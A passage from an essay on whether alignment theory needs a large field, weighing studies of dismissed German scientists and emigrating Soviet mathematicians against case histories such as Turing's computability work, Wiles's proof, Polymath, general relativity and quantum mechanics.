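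Departments that had lost people to the dismissals were still doing substantially worse fifty years later, according to a 2016 study that Waldinger describes in an interview for Clarivate's *Web of Science Backfiles Illuminate a Dark Past*. Waldinger attributes much of this to recruitment. Once a department loses its stars, the quality of its new hires collapses, perhaps because nobody left can recognise good candidates or because good candidates no longer want to come. The same study compared the dismissals with Allied bombing of university buildings and found that losing 10% of a department's scientific talent reduced its output four times as much as losing 10% of its physical capital.

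Departments declined for fifty years even though the professors who stayed were no less productive, because a department's output is the sum of what its members produce. An affected department immediately lost the work of the people it dismissed, who were often the best in their fields. It then recruited weaker replacements and trained weaker students, and these people made up a growing share of the department as the older professors retired. Another version of *Peer Effects in Science* suggests that students were affected more than professors because young researchers do not yet belong to a professional network outside their university.

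The same pattern appears when departments gain a star. *How stars matter* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2017) studied recruitment in evolutionary biology. A star's arrival did not raise the overall output of existing colleagues, because those in related areas produced more while others produced less. The department benefited mainly by recruiting better people afterwards. This is weaker evidence than dismissals provide, because departments choose when to hire, and an improving department may attract both a star and good recruits.

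A small field may therefore be most vulnerable in its training of new researchers. In the epidemic model of how fields grow, a field shrinks if each researcher trains fewer than one successor on average. Losing a few good supervisors could push a field below that level even if everyone else worked as well as before. But Waldinger's estimates for students measure the effect of professors' quality, not their number, so they are not evidence that a small, excellent group would train people badly.

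### When Soviet mathematicians came to America

The economists Borjas and Doran studied what happens when many able people suddenly join a field. They could do this because Soviet mathematics had been isolated. The Soviet authorities opened letters to and from abroad, and mathematicians needed special permission to publish outside the country. Soviet and American mathematicians had come to specialise in different subjects. Between 1984 and 1989, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American paper on the subject, but only 0.06 papers in statistics for every American one.

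More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated after the Soviet Union collapsed, many of them to the United States. Almost nobody had expected the collapse, so American mathematicians had not chosen their subjects with this competition in mind. Those who worked on integral equations gained many new rivals, while statisticians gained few.

In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), Borjas and Doran found that after Soviet mathematicians emigrated to the United States, the Americans whose research overlapped most with Soviet work became less productive. These Americans were less likely to produce an outstanding, or "home run", paper, and the weaker ones more often moved to lower-ranked institutions or stopped publishing. The émigrés' own papers roughly made up for the loss, but there was no evidence that they greatly increased total output.

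Students supervised by the émigrés had more productive careers than other students at the same institutions, but students whose American supervisors did Soviet-like research lost more than the émigrés' students gained. Newcomers who are excellent teachers can therefore still leave a cohort of students worse off overall if there are too few jobs for everyone they train.

The total number of papers barely grew after a large group of first-rate mathematicians arrived, which seems like bad news for anyone who wants more people in alignment theory. But the number of academic posts and journal pages did not grow much either, and that limits how many papers a field can publish, however many good ideas its members have. The mathematician Persi Diaconis told the *New York Times* in 1990 that the Soviet visits had been "fantastic". His enthusiasm is compatible with a flat count of papers if the visitors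 improved the ideas in them.

### Competition and shared ideas

In *Which Peers Matter?* (2015), Borjas and Doran set out a model that shows how much depends on whether resources grow with the number of researchers. Let L be the number of mathematicians, K the posts, money and equipment they share, and A the stock of ideas. In a simple version of the model, output is

Y = A^φ K^(1−α) L^α,

where φ measures how strongly a larger stock of ideas helps everyone, and α and 1 − α measure how much output depends on people and on resources. If the stock of ideas is proportional to the number of mathematicians, output per mathematician is proportional to

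L^(φ+α−1) K^(1−α).

If the number of mathematicians rises by a small proportion m while resources stay fixed, output per mathematician changes by about (φ − (1 − α))m. If resources grow in the same proportion, it changes by φm.

If φ is 0.1 and 1 − α is 0.3, adding 10% more mathematicians lowers each person's output by about 2% when posts and money stay fixed, because the competition outweighs the new ideas. If posts and money also grow by 10%, each person's output rises by about 1%. The same people can therefore seem to help or hinder one another, depending on the budget. A funder who pays for new alignment theorists usually creates new posts for them, so the American result does not show that they would crowd out existing theorists. New and existing theorists might still compete for the attention of the few people able to check their work.

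### Mathematicians who stayed behind

The same emigration deprived mathematicians who stayed in the former Soviet Union of some of their peers. Borjas and Doran identified 12,224 mathematicians who were active there before the collapse, 1,051 of whom emigrated. For each one who stayed, they calculated the share of peers who left in three overlapping groups: people working on the same topics, people at the same institution, and co-authors. A typical stayer lost 11.7% of the peers working on similar topics, with peers weighted by their earlier papers. About a fifth of those who stayed lost at least one co-author.

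The émigrés had published about twice as much as the others in the decade before 1992, so topics and institutions with many émigrés may have differed from the rest in other ways. Borjas and Doran therefore used only the part of the emigration they could predict from Jewish surnames. Mathematicians with such surnames were more than twice as likely to leave (17.4% against 7.8%), because of Soviet antisemitism and Israel's offer of citizenship. Nobody had chosen a topic or a co-author in the 1980s expecting that Jewish colleagues would soon be free to leave.

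The table gives the main estimates as percentages of the average stayer's output before 1992, which was 0.8 papers a year. The ranges come from Borjas and Doran's standard errors.

| Peers lost | Change in papers for every 10% who left | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| People working on the same topics | +7% | 0% to +14% |
| People at the same institution | +5% | −4% to +14% |
| Co-authors, all stayers | −1% | −5% to +3% |
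| Co-authors, for the 5% of stayers with the best ones | −8% | −13% to −3% |

Losing rivals on the same topic seems to have helped, possibly because the émigrés stopped filling Russian-language journals, which left more pages for everyone else. But stayers who had lost rivals also published more in about forty of the best international journals, where Soviet émigrés had never taken up much space. Borjas and Doran think the departures also freed research posts, for which Soviet scientists had often waited years. The 7% figure is the least certain part of this result because its range just touches zero, but their estimates for the best journals are statistically clearer.

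The institutional result agrees with Waldinger's and is more precise about losses. For mathematicians who lost a tenth of their colleagues, a drop in publications of more than about 4% would be hard to reconcile with the data. A larger drop would be expected if department size were very important to them. Borjas and Doran also looked at the quality of the colleagues who left and found that it made no consistent difference. As in Germany, the gain from freed posts may have offset some loss of useful conversation, so this is evidence about the net effect of local colleagues, not the value of their advice.

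Losing co-authors hurt only the mathematicians whose co-authors were exceptionally good. They published roughly 0.06 fewer papers a year for every 10% of their co-authors who left. When Borjas and Doran excluded papers written with the émigrés, the decline was still about 0.04, so most of it was in work that the stayers did alone or with other people. Borjas and Doran suggest that these stayers missed the chance to try out ideas in casual conversation with someone very able.

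Together with the German results, this is evidence against one version of the minimum-scale claim, that a theorist needs many colleagues in the same building. It is consistent with theorists needing a few very good close collaborators. On this evidence, a funder who doubled a theory group from four to eight by hiring people to work on separate problems would have little reason to expect the original four to produce more. Hiring one exceptional person who worked closely with them would be more likely to raise their output. In either case, the new hires would also produce work of their own, and students might benefit.

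### Mature fields and new ones

The evidence is weaker on whether a whole field can be too small. Soviet mathematics had nearly 200 active mathematicians for each of the 63 subjects in Borjas and Doran's data, and most stayers lost between 7% and 21% of the people working on similar topics. Shrinking a field from 200 people to 170 may simply reduce competition, while shrinking it from ten to two could leave nobody able to find a mistake in a proof. Emigration and dismissal each produced few cases of the second kind.

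Émigrés' theorems also stayed in the literature. A mathematician in Moscow whose rival moved to Princeton could still read the rival's old papers and, after 1992, the new ones too. The natural experiments therefore measure the effect of losing nearby colleagues, or rivals for the same posts, far better than the effect of losing their ideas. But if an alignment theorist leaves for another subject, the field loses all the alignment work they would have done, and few others may be able to replace it.

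Borjas and Doran acknowledge a related limit of their method. They compare mathematicians who lost many peers with others who lost few, but all of them worked in the same discipline, so the comparison cancels any benefit or harm that affected the whole discipline. In the model, φ represents this shared effect and determines whether researchers become more productive as an entire field and its resources grow. Natural experiments within a single discipline cannot estimate φ, which would be the most useful number for assessing the weak form of the claim that alignment theory needs scale.

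Paper counts, like the British grades, are also a poor measure of progress towards a paradigm, because they give no extra weight to a founding idea. Citations help somewhat, and Borjas and Doran found fewer outstanding papers among the Americans who faced Soviet competition. But citations come from people who already share enough concepts to use the work, and a new field has few such people. The German data also cover only about five years after the dismissals, which is short for work that takes a decade to mature.

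The history in Borjas and Doran is more useful on this point than their estimates, although it is only an interpretation of a few cases. Andrey Kolmogorov began producing major results in probability in the 1930s and built a school at Moscow State University that attracted gifted students for four decades. One of them, Vladimir Arnold, later founded symplectic topology. American mathematicians published about three times as many papers overall but did much less in these subjects than the size of their community would predict, which Borjas and Doran attribute to the lack of a comparable pair. The reverse happened in the topology of manifolds, where John Milnor, Raoul Bott and their students produced work that the Soviet Union never matched. In these cases a large community did not make up for the absence of a founder who trained others.

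Such a founder would be hard to place in the table of Soviet losses. In a large field, a mathematician's co-authors, department colleagues and fellow specialists are mostly different people, so Borjas and Doran could estimate the effect of losing each kind. In a theory group of four, one person may be all three and also train the newcomers. Losing that person would probably resemble losing an outstanding co-author or supervisor much more than losing an average colleague.

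## Case histories from mathematics

Histories of particular discoveries are more direct evidence of how many people it takes to produce a founding idea than grades or paper counts are, but the famous ones are a selected sample. Few historians write about mathematicians who spent a decade on a hard problem and got nowhere. In Raussen and Skau's *Interview with Abel Laureate Sir Andrew Wiles* (2016), Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, suggested that mathematicians of past centuries may seem more versatile than today's because "we only remember the very best".

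### Reading a selected sample

Suppose that 1,000 small groups and 50 large ones attempt foundational work, and that 1% of the small groups and 10% of the large ones succeed. The small groups then have 10 successes and the large ones have 5, so two thirds of the famous cases involve a small group, although a large group was ten times as likely to succeed. If the large groups also had ten times as many members, both kinds were equally productive per person. A list of successes can't show how group size affects either the chance of success or productivity per person, because it leaves out the failures.

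Case histories can still show what small groups relied on if each one records how many people worked on the problem, how long they worked, which earlier results they used, who checked the answer, and who developed it afterwards. Often many more people than the discoverer were involved.

### Turing's definition of computation

In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann called the decision problem the main problem of mathematical logic. The problem is to find a method that determines whether any given formula of first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", is provable. Alan Turing learned of it in 1935 from Max Newman's lectures at Cambridge. He was 22, his research had been in probability, and logicians did not know him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing*, he worked on the problem alone for a year, until April 1936.

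The main obstacle was a missing definition. MacTutor's *Alan Mathison Turing* explains that mathematicians could recognise a method when given one, but could not prove that no method existed until they had defined the term. Turing broke down what a person does when calculating by rote into steps that need no insight: reading a symbol, writing or erasing one, moving one square along, and switching to another of a finite number of states. A Turing machine is a finite table of such steps. Turing argued that such a machine exists for every calculation a person can do by following rules.

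Once Turing had the definition, the proof was short. He coded each machine's table as a number, which puts all the machines in a list. If a machine could tell which of them print an endless decimal, one could build a new machine that goes through only those and prints a digit different from the first digit of the first machine's decimal, then one different from the second digit of the second's, and so on. The new machine would print an endless decimal, so it would have to be among them. But its decimal would differ from the Nth machine's at the Nth digit, for every N, so it can't be. Therefore no machine can tell which machines print an endless decimal, and Turing used this result to show that no method solves the decision problem.

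Other people reached the same answer at about the same time. Alonzo Church, working at Princeton with Stephen Kleene and Barkley Rosser, found a definition that looked quite different from Turing's and published it a few months before him. Emil Post published an analysis almost identical to Turing's in the same year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) names nine logicians besides Church and Turing who worked on the decision problem, including Hilbert, Post and Kurt Gödel. The true number was higher, since histories leave out people whose work was unsuccessful, but the field may not have been much larger than alignment theory is today.

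However, that field already had a precise question from Hilbert, and Gödel's 1931 proof that formal systems of arithmetic are incomplete had shown how to reason about such systems from outside. Three similar answers to Hilbert's question appeared within a year, which suggests that these advantages mattered at least as much as Turing's individual talent.

Referees can check a proof line by line, but they have no such test for whether a definition captures an informal idea. Logicians accepted Turing's definition of computability partly because he proved that it covers the same functions as Church's, and partly because they found his account of rote calculation convincing. Gödel had called Church's proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory", and seems to have accepted it only after seeing Turing's.

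Turing also needed help getting his work published. In a letter of 29 May 1936 (Turing Digital Archive, AMT/K/1/40), he reported that Church had just published on the same subject, but that he and Newman thought his method different enough to deserve publication. Newman had to persuade the London Mathematical Society of this. Turing then went to Princeton to work with Church. Jack Copeland (2004), who describes how Newman's lecture launched the research in *Computable Numbers*, also reprints Turing's letters home, in which Turing complains of poor attendance at his December 1936 lecture and, by late February 1937, mentions only two requests for copies of the paper.

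Turing did little to promote his definition. Textbooks by Martin Davis in 1958 and Marvin Minsky in 1967 did more, and complexity theorists, whose field has the kind of paradigm that alignment lacks, adopted his machines in the 1970s. One person produced the founding definition in a year, but others needed decades to build a large field on it.

### Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat claimed to have a proof in 1637. By the late twentieth century, mathematicians had exhausted the traditional methods, and most professionals had stopped thinking about the problem.

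It became approachable again because of other people's work. In 1985 Gerhard Frey took a hypothetical solution, aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ, and used it to write down the equation

y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ).

This is an elliptic curve, a type of equation that number theorists had studied intensively. Frey suggested that this curve would be too unusual to satisfy the modularity conjecture, which links every elliptic curve with rational coefficients to highly symmetric functions called modular forms. Jean-Pierre Serre worked out what the argument still needed, and Kenneth Ribet proved it in 1986. From then on, anyone who proved the modularity conjecture for a broad enough class of curves would also prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

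Wiles began at once and worked in private for seven years. According to his biography for the Abel Prize (2016), he told only his wife because he feared attention would break his concentration. He was unusually well prepared, having studied elliptic curves with his supervisor John Coates and modular curves with Barry Mazur. In an autobiographical essay for the Shaw Prize, he recalls needing five years to reduce the problem to a kind of question he already knew, and two more to reach what he believed was a proof.

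Wiles presented his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993, and six referees examined the manuscript for a journal. Nick Katz, a colleague at Princeton, checked the argument and emailed Wiles about each difficulty. In late August, one of Katz's questions exposed a gap that Wiles could not fill, according to Nautilus' *How Math's Most Famous Proof Nearly Broke*. Wiles eventually asked Richard Taylor, a former student, to help, and they finished in September 1994. Faltings (1995) points out in *The Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by R. Taylor and A. Wiles* that they found a way around the gap rather than closing it.

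The last stage of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took roughly eight years of Wiles's time and less than one of Taylor's, or about nine person-years, which a small grant could pay for. But that total excludes more than a century of earlier number theory. Wiles doubts that anyone in the nineteenth century could have solved the problem, because too much of the necessary mathematics did not yet exist.

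It also leaves out the people who checked the proof. Without a reader as careful as Katz, Wiles might have published a flawed proof. Alignment theory would struggle to provide six independent specialists to referee one long proof, since the theory groups in McAleese's 2025 headcount had 12 people in total. Computer-checked proofs written by AI agents may reduce the need for referees. The wider field also mattered after the proof was finished. Darmon (2007), in *A Proof of the Full Shimura-Taniyama-Weil Conjecture Is Announced*, reports that four mathematicians, including Taylor, extended the result to all elliptic curves with rational coefficients six years after Wiles's first announcement.

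### The Italian school and Grothendieck's rebuilding

Algebraic geometry is the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations. Over a few decades, an Italian school whose prominent members included Guido Castelnuovo and Federigo Enriques classified algebraic surfaces. *Objectivity and Rigor in Classical Italian Algebraic Geometry*, by De Toffoli and Fontanari, calls this a historic breakthrough. The school relied heavily on geometric intuition. Mumford (2011), in *Intuition and Rigor and Enriques's Quest*, describes a glaring gap in its theory, a central theorem that its members could not prove geometrically. Henri Poincaré had proved it using analysis, so the theory was sound, but his methods were alien to the Italians. Enriques and Francesco Severi argued for years about whether proposed geometric proofs were correct.

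Severi also published false results. In 1946 he claimed to prove that a surface of degree 6 in three-dimensional space has at most 52 nodes (points where the surface pinches together), but one such surface has 65. A claim he made in 1934 about curves and points on surfaces stood until David Mumford refuted it in 1968. According to *Italian school of algebraic geometry* on Kris Yotam's wiki, Severi refused to accept that his arguments were inadequate, and by the 1940s mathematicians elsewhere doubted the school's foundations.

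The Italians had plenty of talent and a long record of success, but they lacked definitions precise enough to settle their disputes. Adding members who reasoned the same way would probably have produced more disputed theorems without solving this problem.

Mathematicians in other countries gradually supplied the missing foundations. In 1955 Serre brought sheaves, a tool for combining local information into a whole, into abstract algebraic geometry. Alexander Grothendieck replaced the subject's basic objects with far more general ones, called schemes, which let mathematicians reason geometrically even about equations in whole numbers. By his own account, he put nearly all his energy into mathematical research for the 25 years up to 1969.

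Grothendieck led the rebuilding, but many others helped carry it out. Cartier (2015) writes in *Alexander Grothendieck* that first-rank colleagues and disciples took up and developed his programme. Luc Illusie started attending Grothendieck's seminar at the IHES, a research institute near Paris, in 1964. In Illusie, Bloch and Drinfeld's *Reminiscences of Grothendieck and His School*, he recalls that the seminar met on Tuesdays for an hour and a half and that Grothendieck gave most of the talks.

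Scharlau's *Who Is Alexander Grothendieck?* credits the rebuilt theory with making three famous proofs possible. Pierre Deligne completed the proof of the Weil conjectures, which concern the number of solutions to equations in finite number systems. Gerd Faltings proved the Mordell conjecture, and Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem. Wiles's nine person-years therefore depended partly on the work of Grothendieck's school.

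Grothendieck's school resembles those around Kolmogorov and Milnor, and is some evidence that a group the size of a seminar can rebuild a subject. But Grothendieck inherited many classical results and unsolved conjectures, so his group could judge new definitions by whether they explained the results and helped prove the conjectures. Alignment theorists have much less to test their definitions against.

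### Grassmann's unread algebra

Hermann Grassmann, a German schoolteacher, had many of the right definitions but almost no readers. In 1832 he began to develop a way of calculating directly with geometric objects, which he first applied, according to MacTutor, in an examination essay on the theory of tides. He wrote his main book, on what he called the theory of extension, between spring 1842 and autumn 1843, and published it in 1844. In the foreword he proposed a purely abstract branch of mathematics, with laws like those of geometry but not restricted to physical space. The book contains much of what students now learn as linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and the spaces they form, and MacTutor's *Hermann Günter Grassmann* calls it a masterpiece of originality.

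Grassmann published a new version of his 1844 book in 1862, thirty years after he had started the work, but mathematicians still paid little attention. According to a remark in nLab's *Hermann Grassmann*, he was better known in his lifetime as a philologist, partly for translating the Rig Veda, a collection of ancient Sanskrit hymns. People blamed the neglect on the novelty of his ideas and on his style, since the 1844 book derived its subject from general philosophical concepts before reaching the mathematics.

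Nineteenth-century mathematics had plenty of people, so the size of the field does not explain the delay in recognizing Grassmann's work. He lacked someone who understood it and could explain it in familiar terms, or show that it solved a problem other mathematicians cared about. Turing had Newman, who argued for publishing his paper, and Church, who reviewed it and coined the name "Turing machine". An isolated alignment theorist could easily lack this kind of support, as Grassmann did.

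Grassmann's ideas eventually spread, and his work contributed to the concept of a recursive function, which Church used in 1936. But his case is subject to selection bias, because historians remember him for having turned out to be right, while other isolated theorists with equally good ideas may have been forgotten. A funder who needed results within ten or twenty years would have had to count even Grassmann as a failure.

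### Polymath and open collaboration

In 2009 Timothy Gowers used his blog to ask whether massively collaborative mathematics was possible, and invited anyone to help with a test case. He chose the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which is about noughts and crosses on a board with k cells along each side and any number of dimensions. The theorem states that for any fixed fraction of the cells, however small, a board with enough dimensions will have a complete line in every selection of that size. The existing proof, from 1991, used sophisticated tools from other branches of mathematics, and Gowers wanted a more elementary one.

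Gowers announced a solution to the Polymath 1 problem within six weeks. Polysoph's *An Analysis of Polymath 1* counts 133 contributors and more than 1,270 comments over 112 days. However, Scientific American's *Problem Solved, LOL* calls the project a little disappointing because just six people, all professional mathematicians, did most of the work. Those six were under 5% of the contributors, and even working full-time for all 16 weeks, they would have spent less than two person-years on the proof. An early tally by Nielsen shows a similar concentration on the project's wiki, which had about 59 pages but only 11 registered contributors.

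In Polymath discussions, a few people wrote most of the comments, but nearly everyone added something influential, and a single remark from an occasional contributor could change the direction of the work. The number of comments also grew more than proportionally with the number of contributors. This looks like the weak form of the claim about scale, although comments are an even cruder measure of progress than papers.

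Later projects had mixed results. Polymath5 began in 2010 with a problem posed by Paul Erdős. He conjectured that in any infinite sequence of +1s and −1s, you can get a total as far from zero as you want by adding up every dth term, with a suitable choice of d and stopping point. Inverse's *Dream Teams* reports that the project had fizzled out by 2012. Terence Tao proved the conjecture in 2015, combining his own ideas with some arguments from Polymath.

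Polymath8 started from Yitang Zhang's 2013 proof that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 70 million of each other. According to ThatsMaths' *Massive Collaboration in Maths* (2019), the project refined Zhang's techniques to reduce this distance to 4,680, then combined them with those used by James Maynard to reach 246.

In both later cases, individuals supplied the decisive new ideas, while the group did preparatory work or improved the result. This is consistent with Wu and colleagues' study of small and large teams, but two projects are far too few to confirm its findings. ThatsMaths counts 15 formal projects after the first, so the format stayed in use but did not become common in mathematics.

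### Proofs and definitions

Wiles and the Polymath contributors knew exactly which statements they wanted to prove. Turing had a clear question but needed a new definition to answer it. Grassmann and Grothendieck mainly created new concepts. The number of people who can usefully work together probably depends on which of these tasks they face.

Once a theorem has been stated, strangers can share the goal of proving it and agree on what would count as success. They can try different approaches in parallel, and referees can find the mistakes. Before anyone has suitable definitions, the work is much harder to divide, because two people may not be working on the same problem. Wiles makes a related point in the interview with Raussen and Skau, where he says that good problems concentrate the mind, and that without them mathematicians can spread out too far and become unsure what is of value.

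Alignment theory includes both proving theorems and finding definitions. ARC's search for better ways to estimate a neural network's average output is closer to proving a theorem, since anyone can compare a proposed algorithm with averaging the network's outputs on random inputs. An asymptotic guarantee is also a theorem, but someone must first define unsafe behaviour and choose realistic assumptions about training. Agent foundations is almost entirely a search for definitions.

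The field as a whole probably has more in common with logic before 1936 than with number theory in 1986. Researchers can often recognise behaviour that people did not intend, much as mathematicians could recognise a method when they saw one. But until someone defines such behaviour precisely, they can't prove that a training procedure always avoids it, or that no procedure can. Christiano's practice of looking for a plausible failure story allows progress without that definition, but it can't provide a proof.

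If this comparison is right, it counts against the strong form of the minimum-scale claim. Turing worked alone, and Church had only a few close colleagues. More people would not necessarily have produced their definitions sooner. The Italian school shows that a successful group can work for years without the definitions it needs.

But good definitions may be harder to recognise in alignment. Logicians all knew what it was like to calculate by rote, so they could judge whether Turing had left anything out. Alignment researchers have no equally clear shared sense of what it means for an AI far more capable than people to do what people intend. Independent definitions could partly make up for this if they turned out to be equivalent, as Turing's and Church's did. That would require at least two groups working separately, and enough people who understand both definitions to notice that they agree.

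## Case histories from theoretical physics

Theoretical physicists sometimes have to invent concepts before they can state their problem properly, as Turing did, but unlike him they can check the result against measurements. The same small profession produced general relativity and quantum mechanics within about twenty years, but very different numbers of people developed them.

### The size of the profession

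*Physics in 1900* (Wróblewski, 2000) comb​ines a survey by the historian John Heilbron and co-workers with a second estimate that gave more detail on eastern Europe. Taking the larger figure for each country gives 1,083 academic physicists worldwide around 1900, less than twice the roughly 600 people McAleese counted in technical AI safety. Germany and the United States had 195 each, and Switzerland had 47.

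Two modern biographical dictionaries have entries for 184 and 194 of the physicists active in 1900, more than one in six in each case. Wróblewski thinks the proportion was much smaller by 2000. If the weak form of the claim about scale were true, the proportion should have risen as the field grew. However, early members of a field have easier discoveries left to make, and later dictionaries include them for those discoveries.

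Few physicists in 1909 were theorists. Wróblewski (2010), in *Physics 1909*, counted 2,159 papers by 1,595 authors in a leading abstracts journal for that year. 78% of the papers were experimental, and only 366 were theoretical. If theorists published at the same rate as everyone else, about 270 people wrote the theoretical papers. Hardly any of them were interested in relativity or quanta. In August 1909, J. J. Thomson spent most of his presidential address to the British Association on the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. He did not mention Einstein, who had proposed abandoning the ether four years earlier.

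### General relativity, 1907–1915

Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity rules out any influence faster than light, but in Newton's theory gravity acts instantly at any distance. Einstein's first step toward resolving this conflict, in 1907, was the equivalence principle. Someone in a small closed room cannot tell whether the room is accelerating steadily or standing still in a uniform gravitational field. A beam of light crossing an accelerating room looks bent to the people inside, so gravity should bend light too.

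According to Sauer (2013), in *Marcel Grossmann and his contribution to the general theory of relativity*, Einstein then left the problem alone until the summer of 1911, when he realised that astronomers might see starlight bend near the Sun during an eclipse. He deduced that the speed of light c depends on the gravitational potential Φ, roughly as

c = c₀(1 + Φ/c₀²),

where c₀ is the speed far from any mass. In this version a single number at each point describes gravity.

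Early in 1912 Max Abraham published a rival theory that used the same relation. Einstein found an inconsistency in it, which Abraham conceded, and the dispute led Einstein to publish two attempts of his own within weeks. The second corrected the first by counting the energy of the gravitational field as a source of gravity. Because gravity then produces more gravity, the equations had to be non-linear, which made them much harder to find and solve.

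Einstein next considered rotation, and one number at each point was no longer enough. He needed the general formula for the interval ds between two nearby events,

ds² = Σ gᵢₖ dxᵢ dxₖ,

where i and k each run over the four coordinates of space and time. The g's amount to ten independent numbers at each point. Einstein wanted equations that would determine them from the matter present and keep the same form in any coordinates, but he did not know the mathematics for this.

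Marcel Grossmann, a former classmate of Einstein's, was now a professor of geometry in Zurich and had just helped to bring Einstein back there. He told Einstein about a calculus that Gregorio Ricci-Curbastro and Tullio Levi-Civita had published in 1901. Sauer argues that Grossmann did more than point Einstein to it. He rebuilt the calculus in a more general form, introduced the word "tensor" for its objects, and proved that the equation for the balance of energy and momentum holds in any coordinates. That settled how matter moves once the g's are known and left the other half of the problem, how matter determines the g's.

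On one page of Einstein's notebook from this period, Grossmann's name is next to the Riemann tensor, which measures curvature and from which Einstein eventually built the correct field equations. They tried it and gave it up, mainly because they thought it could not reproduce Newton's law for weak gravity. Sauer judges that the theory they published in 1913 had every ingredient of general relativity except the correct field equations.

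Einstein defended the 1913 theory for more than two years. He and his friend Michele Besso tested it on Mercury, whose elliptical orbit slowly turns. Newtonian calculations left 43 arcseconds of this turning per century unexplained, and the new theory accounted for only 18. Einstein kept the theory anyway, but abandoned it in the autumn of 1915 after finding that it also failed to treat rotation as equivalent to gravity. He then went back to the curvature tensor.

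By then Einstein had a competitor in David Hilbert, who had taken up the problem after Einstein lectured at Göttingen that summer. They wrote to each other through November as both searched for the equations. On 18 November Einstein presented a calculation that gave Mercury's 43 arcseconds. His equations still lacked a term, but that term vanishes in empty space, so the result was still correct. He presented the complete equations on 25 November. Hilbert had submitted a paper five days earlier, but he revised it before publication, and historians generally credit Einstein with the theory.

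Einstein and Grossmann built general relativity, and perhaps four other people directly affected its course: Abraham, Besso, Hilbert and Levi-Civita. Levi-Civita, for example, criticised one of Einstein's proofs by letter in 1915. Einstein worked on the problem for a little over four years from the summer of 1911, alongside other research, and Grossmann for less than two. Together they spent at most about six person-years, compared with nine for Wiles and Taylor on Fermat's Last Theorem. Neither total includes the decades of earlier mathematics behind the work.

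### Quantum mechanics, 1925–1927

Joas (2025), in *The Role of Applications in the History of Quantum Mechanics*, contrasts a relativity revolution centred on Einstein with a quantum revolution that involved several dozen people in several cities. *Revisiting the Forman Thesis* (2022) finds that no other great scientific innovation of the period had so many important contributions overlapping in time.

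Physicists had been working since 1913 with Niels Bohr's model of the atom, which added special rules to classical mechanics. The model explained the light that hydrogen emits, but not the spectrum of helium, which has one more electron, or the anomalous Zeeman effect, a pattern in how spectral lines split in a magnetic field. *Kvantemekanikkens oprindelse (1925–1927)*, a short history in Danish by Joas, describes how a consistent theory replaced these rules within about two years. The table lists the main steps.

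| Date | Authors | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| July 1925 | Heisenberg | Replaced an electron's position and momentum with quantities observable in spectra |
| September 1925 | Born and Jordan | Recognised Heisenberg's arithmetic as the algebra of matrices |
| October 1925 | Pauli | Derived the hydrogen spectrum from the new theory |
| Autumn 1925 | Dirac | Reached the same algebra from classical mechanics |
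| November 1925 | Born, Heisenberg and Jordan | Completed the matrix version of the theory |
| First half of 1926 | Schrödinger | Published a version based on waves |
| March 1926 | Schrödinger, Eckart and Pauli | Showed that the two versions are equivalent |
| Summer 1926 | Born | Interpreted the waves as probabilities |
| March 1927 | Heisenberg | Published the uncertainty principle |
| September 1927 | Bohr | Proposed the interpretation later associated with Copenhagen |

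These papers have eight authors between them, but the community around them was much larger. More than 200 publications on the new theory appeared within 18 months of Heisenberg's first paper, most of them by scientists under 30 without permanent posts, according to an abstract from the University of British Columbia's chemistry department. Kojevnikov's *Knabenphysik* (German for "boys' physics") describes a group of about 200 postdoctoral researchers and graduate students. If eight of roughly 200 people wrote the founding papers, they made up 4% of the group, close to the share of Polymath contributors who did most of the work on its first problem.

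The other 96% also contributed concepts. Joas argues that the many applications of quantum mechanics after 1926 helped to form the theory itself, though historians have often treated them as routine problem-solving with a finished theory. Max Born arrived at the probability interpretation while trying to calculate how particles scatter off atoms. Wolfgang Pauli had proposed in January 1925 that no two electrons in an atom can share the same state, but he had no explanation for it. Physicists worked out the rule's physical meaning only by applying quantum mechanics to systems with many particles. This complicates the idea, suggested by Kuhn's account of paradigms, that large numbers of researchers matter mainly after a few people have supplied the concepts, because some of the concepts of quantum mechanics came from people using the theory while it was still incomplete.

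Having many physicists also sped up the work. *Revisiting the Forman Thesis* points out that a journal could publish a paper two or three months after receiving it, and that another author might cite it in a new submission a month later. A chain of four to six papers, each responding to the one before, could therefore fit into eighteen months. Proof sheets circulated even faster, and Paul Dirac, in Cambridge, worked from proofs of Heisenberg's paper.

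The older quantum theory had developed mainly at Arnold Sommerfeld's school in Munich, Born's in Göttingen and Bohr's in Copenhagen. Werner Heisenberg trained at all three before he was 24. His first paper on the new quantum mechanics grew out of work with Bohr's assistant Hendrik Kramers on how atoms scatter light. Born and Pascual Jordan, who had trained in mathematics at Göttingen, saw that the paper's strange multiplication rule was matrix algebra. As with Einstein and Grossmann in general relativity, a physicist had the idea and someone nearby knew which existing mathematics it needed.

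No institution ran the work, though Bohr's institute came closest because almost everyone in the new community wanted to visit it. Kojevnikov (2013), in *The Copenhagen community*, traces its rise to a Danish state fund for foreign visitors and a Rockefeller Foundation grant, small by the foundation's standards, followed by fellowships. The money mattered mostly because it let young people move between groups that knew different things. Denmark's neutrality in the First World War also helped, according to Physics Today's *Something rotten in the state of Denmark* (2023), because scientists from both sides could meet there while the former Allies were boycotting German science. Bohr's research programme was in difficulty by the mid-1920s, and Kojevnikov credits the visitors' new skills with rescuing it.

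The theory may not have needed so many people. Dirac found the basic rules of the new algebra shortly after Born and Jordan, and the hydrogen spectrum shortly after Pauli. Schrödinger reached an equivalent theory from a different starting point. With this much duplication, the community could probably have lost any one of its founders and still had the theory a few years later. The community was therefore larger than whatever minimum applied to quantum mechanics, but the history does not show by how much.

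Culture may also have affected the timing. In 1971 the historian Paul Forman argued that German physicists gave up strict causality partly to please a public that had turned against it after Germany lost the First World War. His critics replied that unsolved problems in physics were reason enough. If Forman is even partly right, the sudden progress of 1925 owed something to physicists' willingness to give up causality, and adding researchers doesn't guarantee that kind of willingness.

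### Einstein's unified field theory

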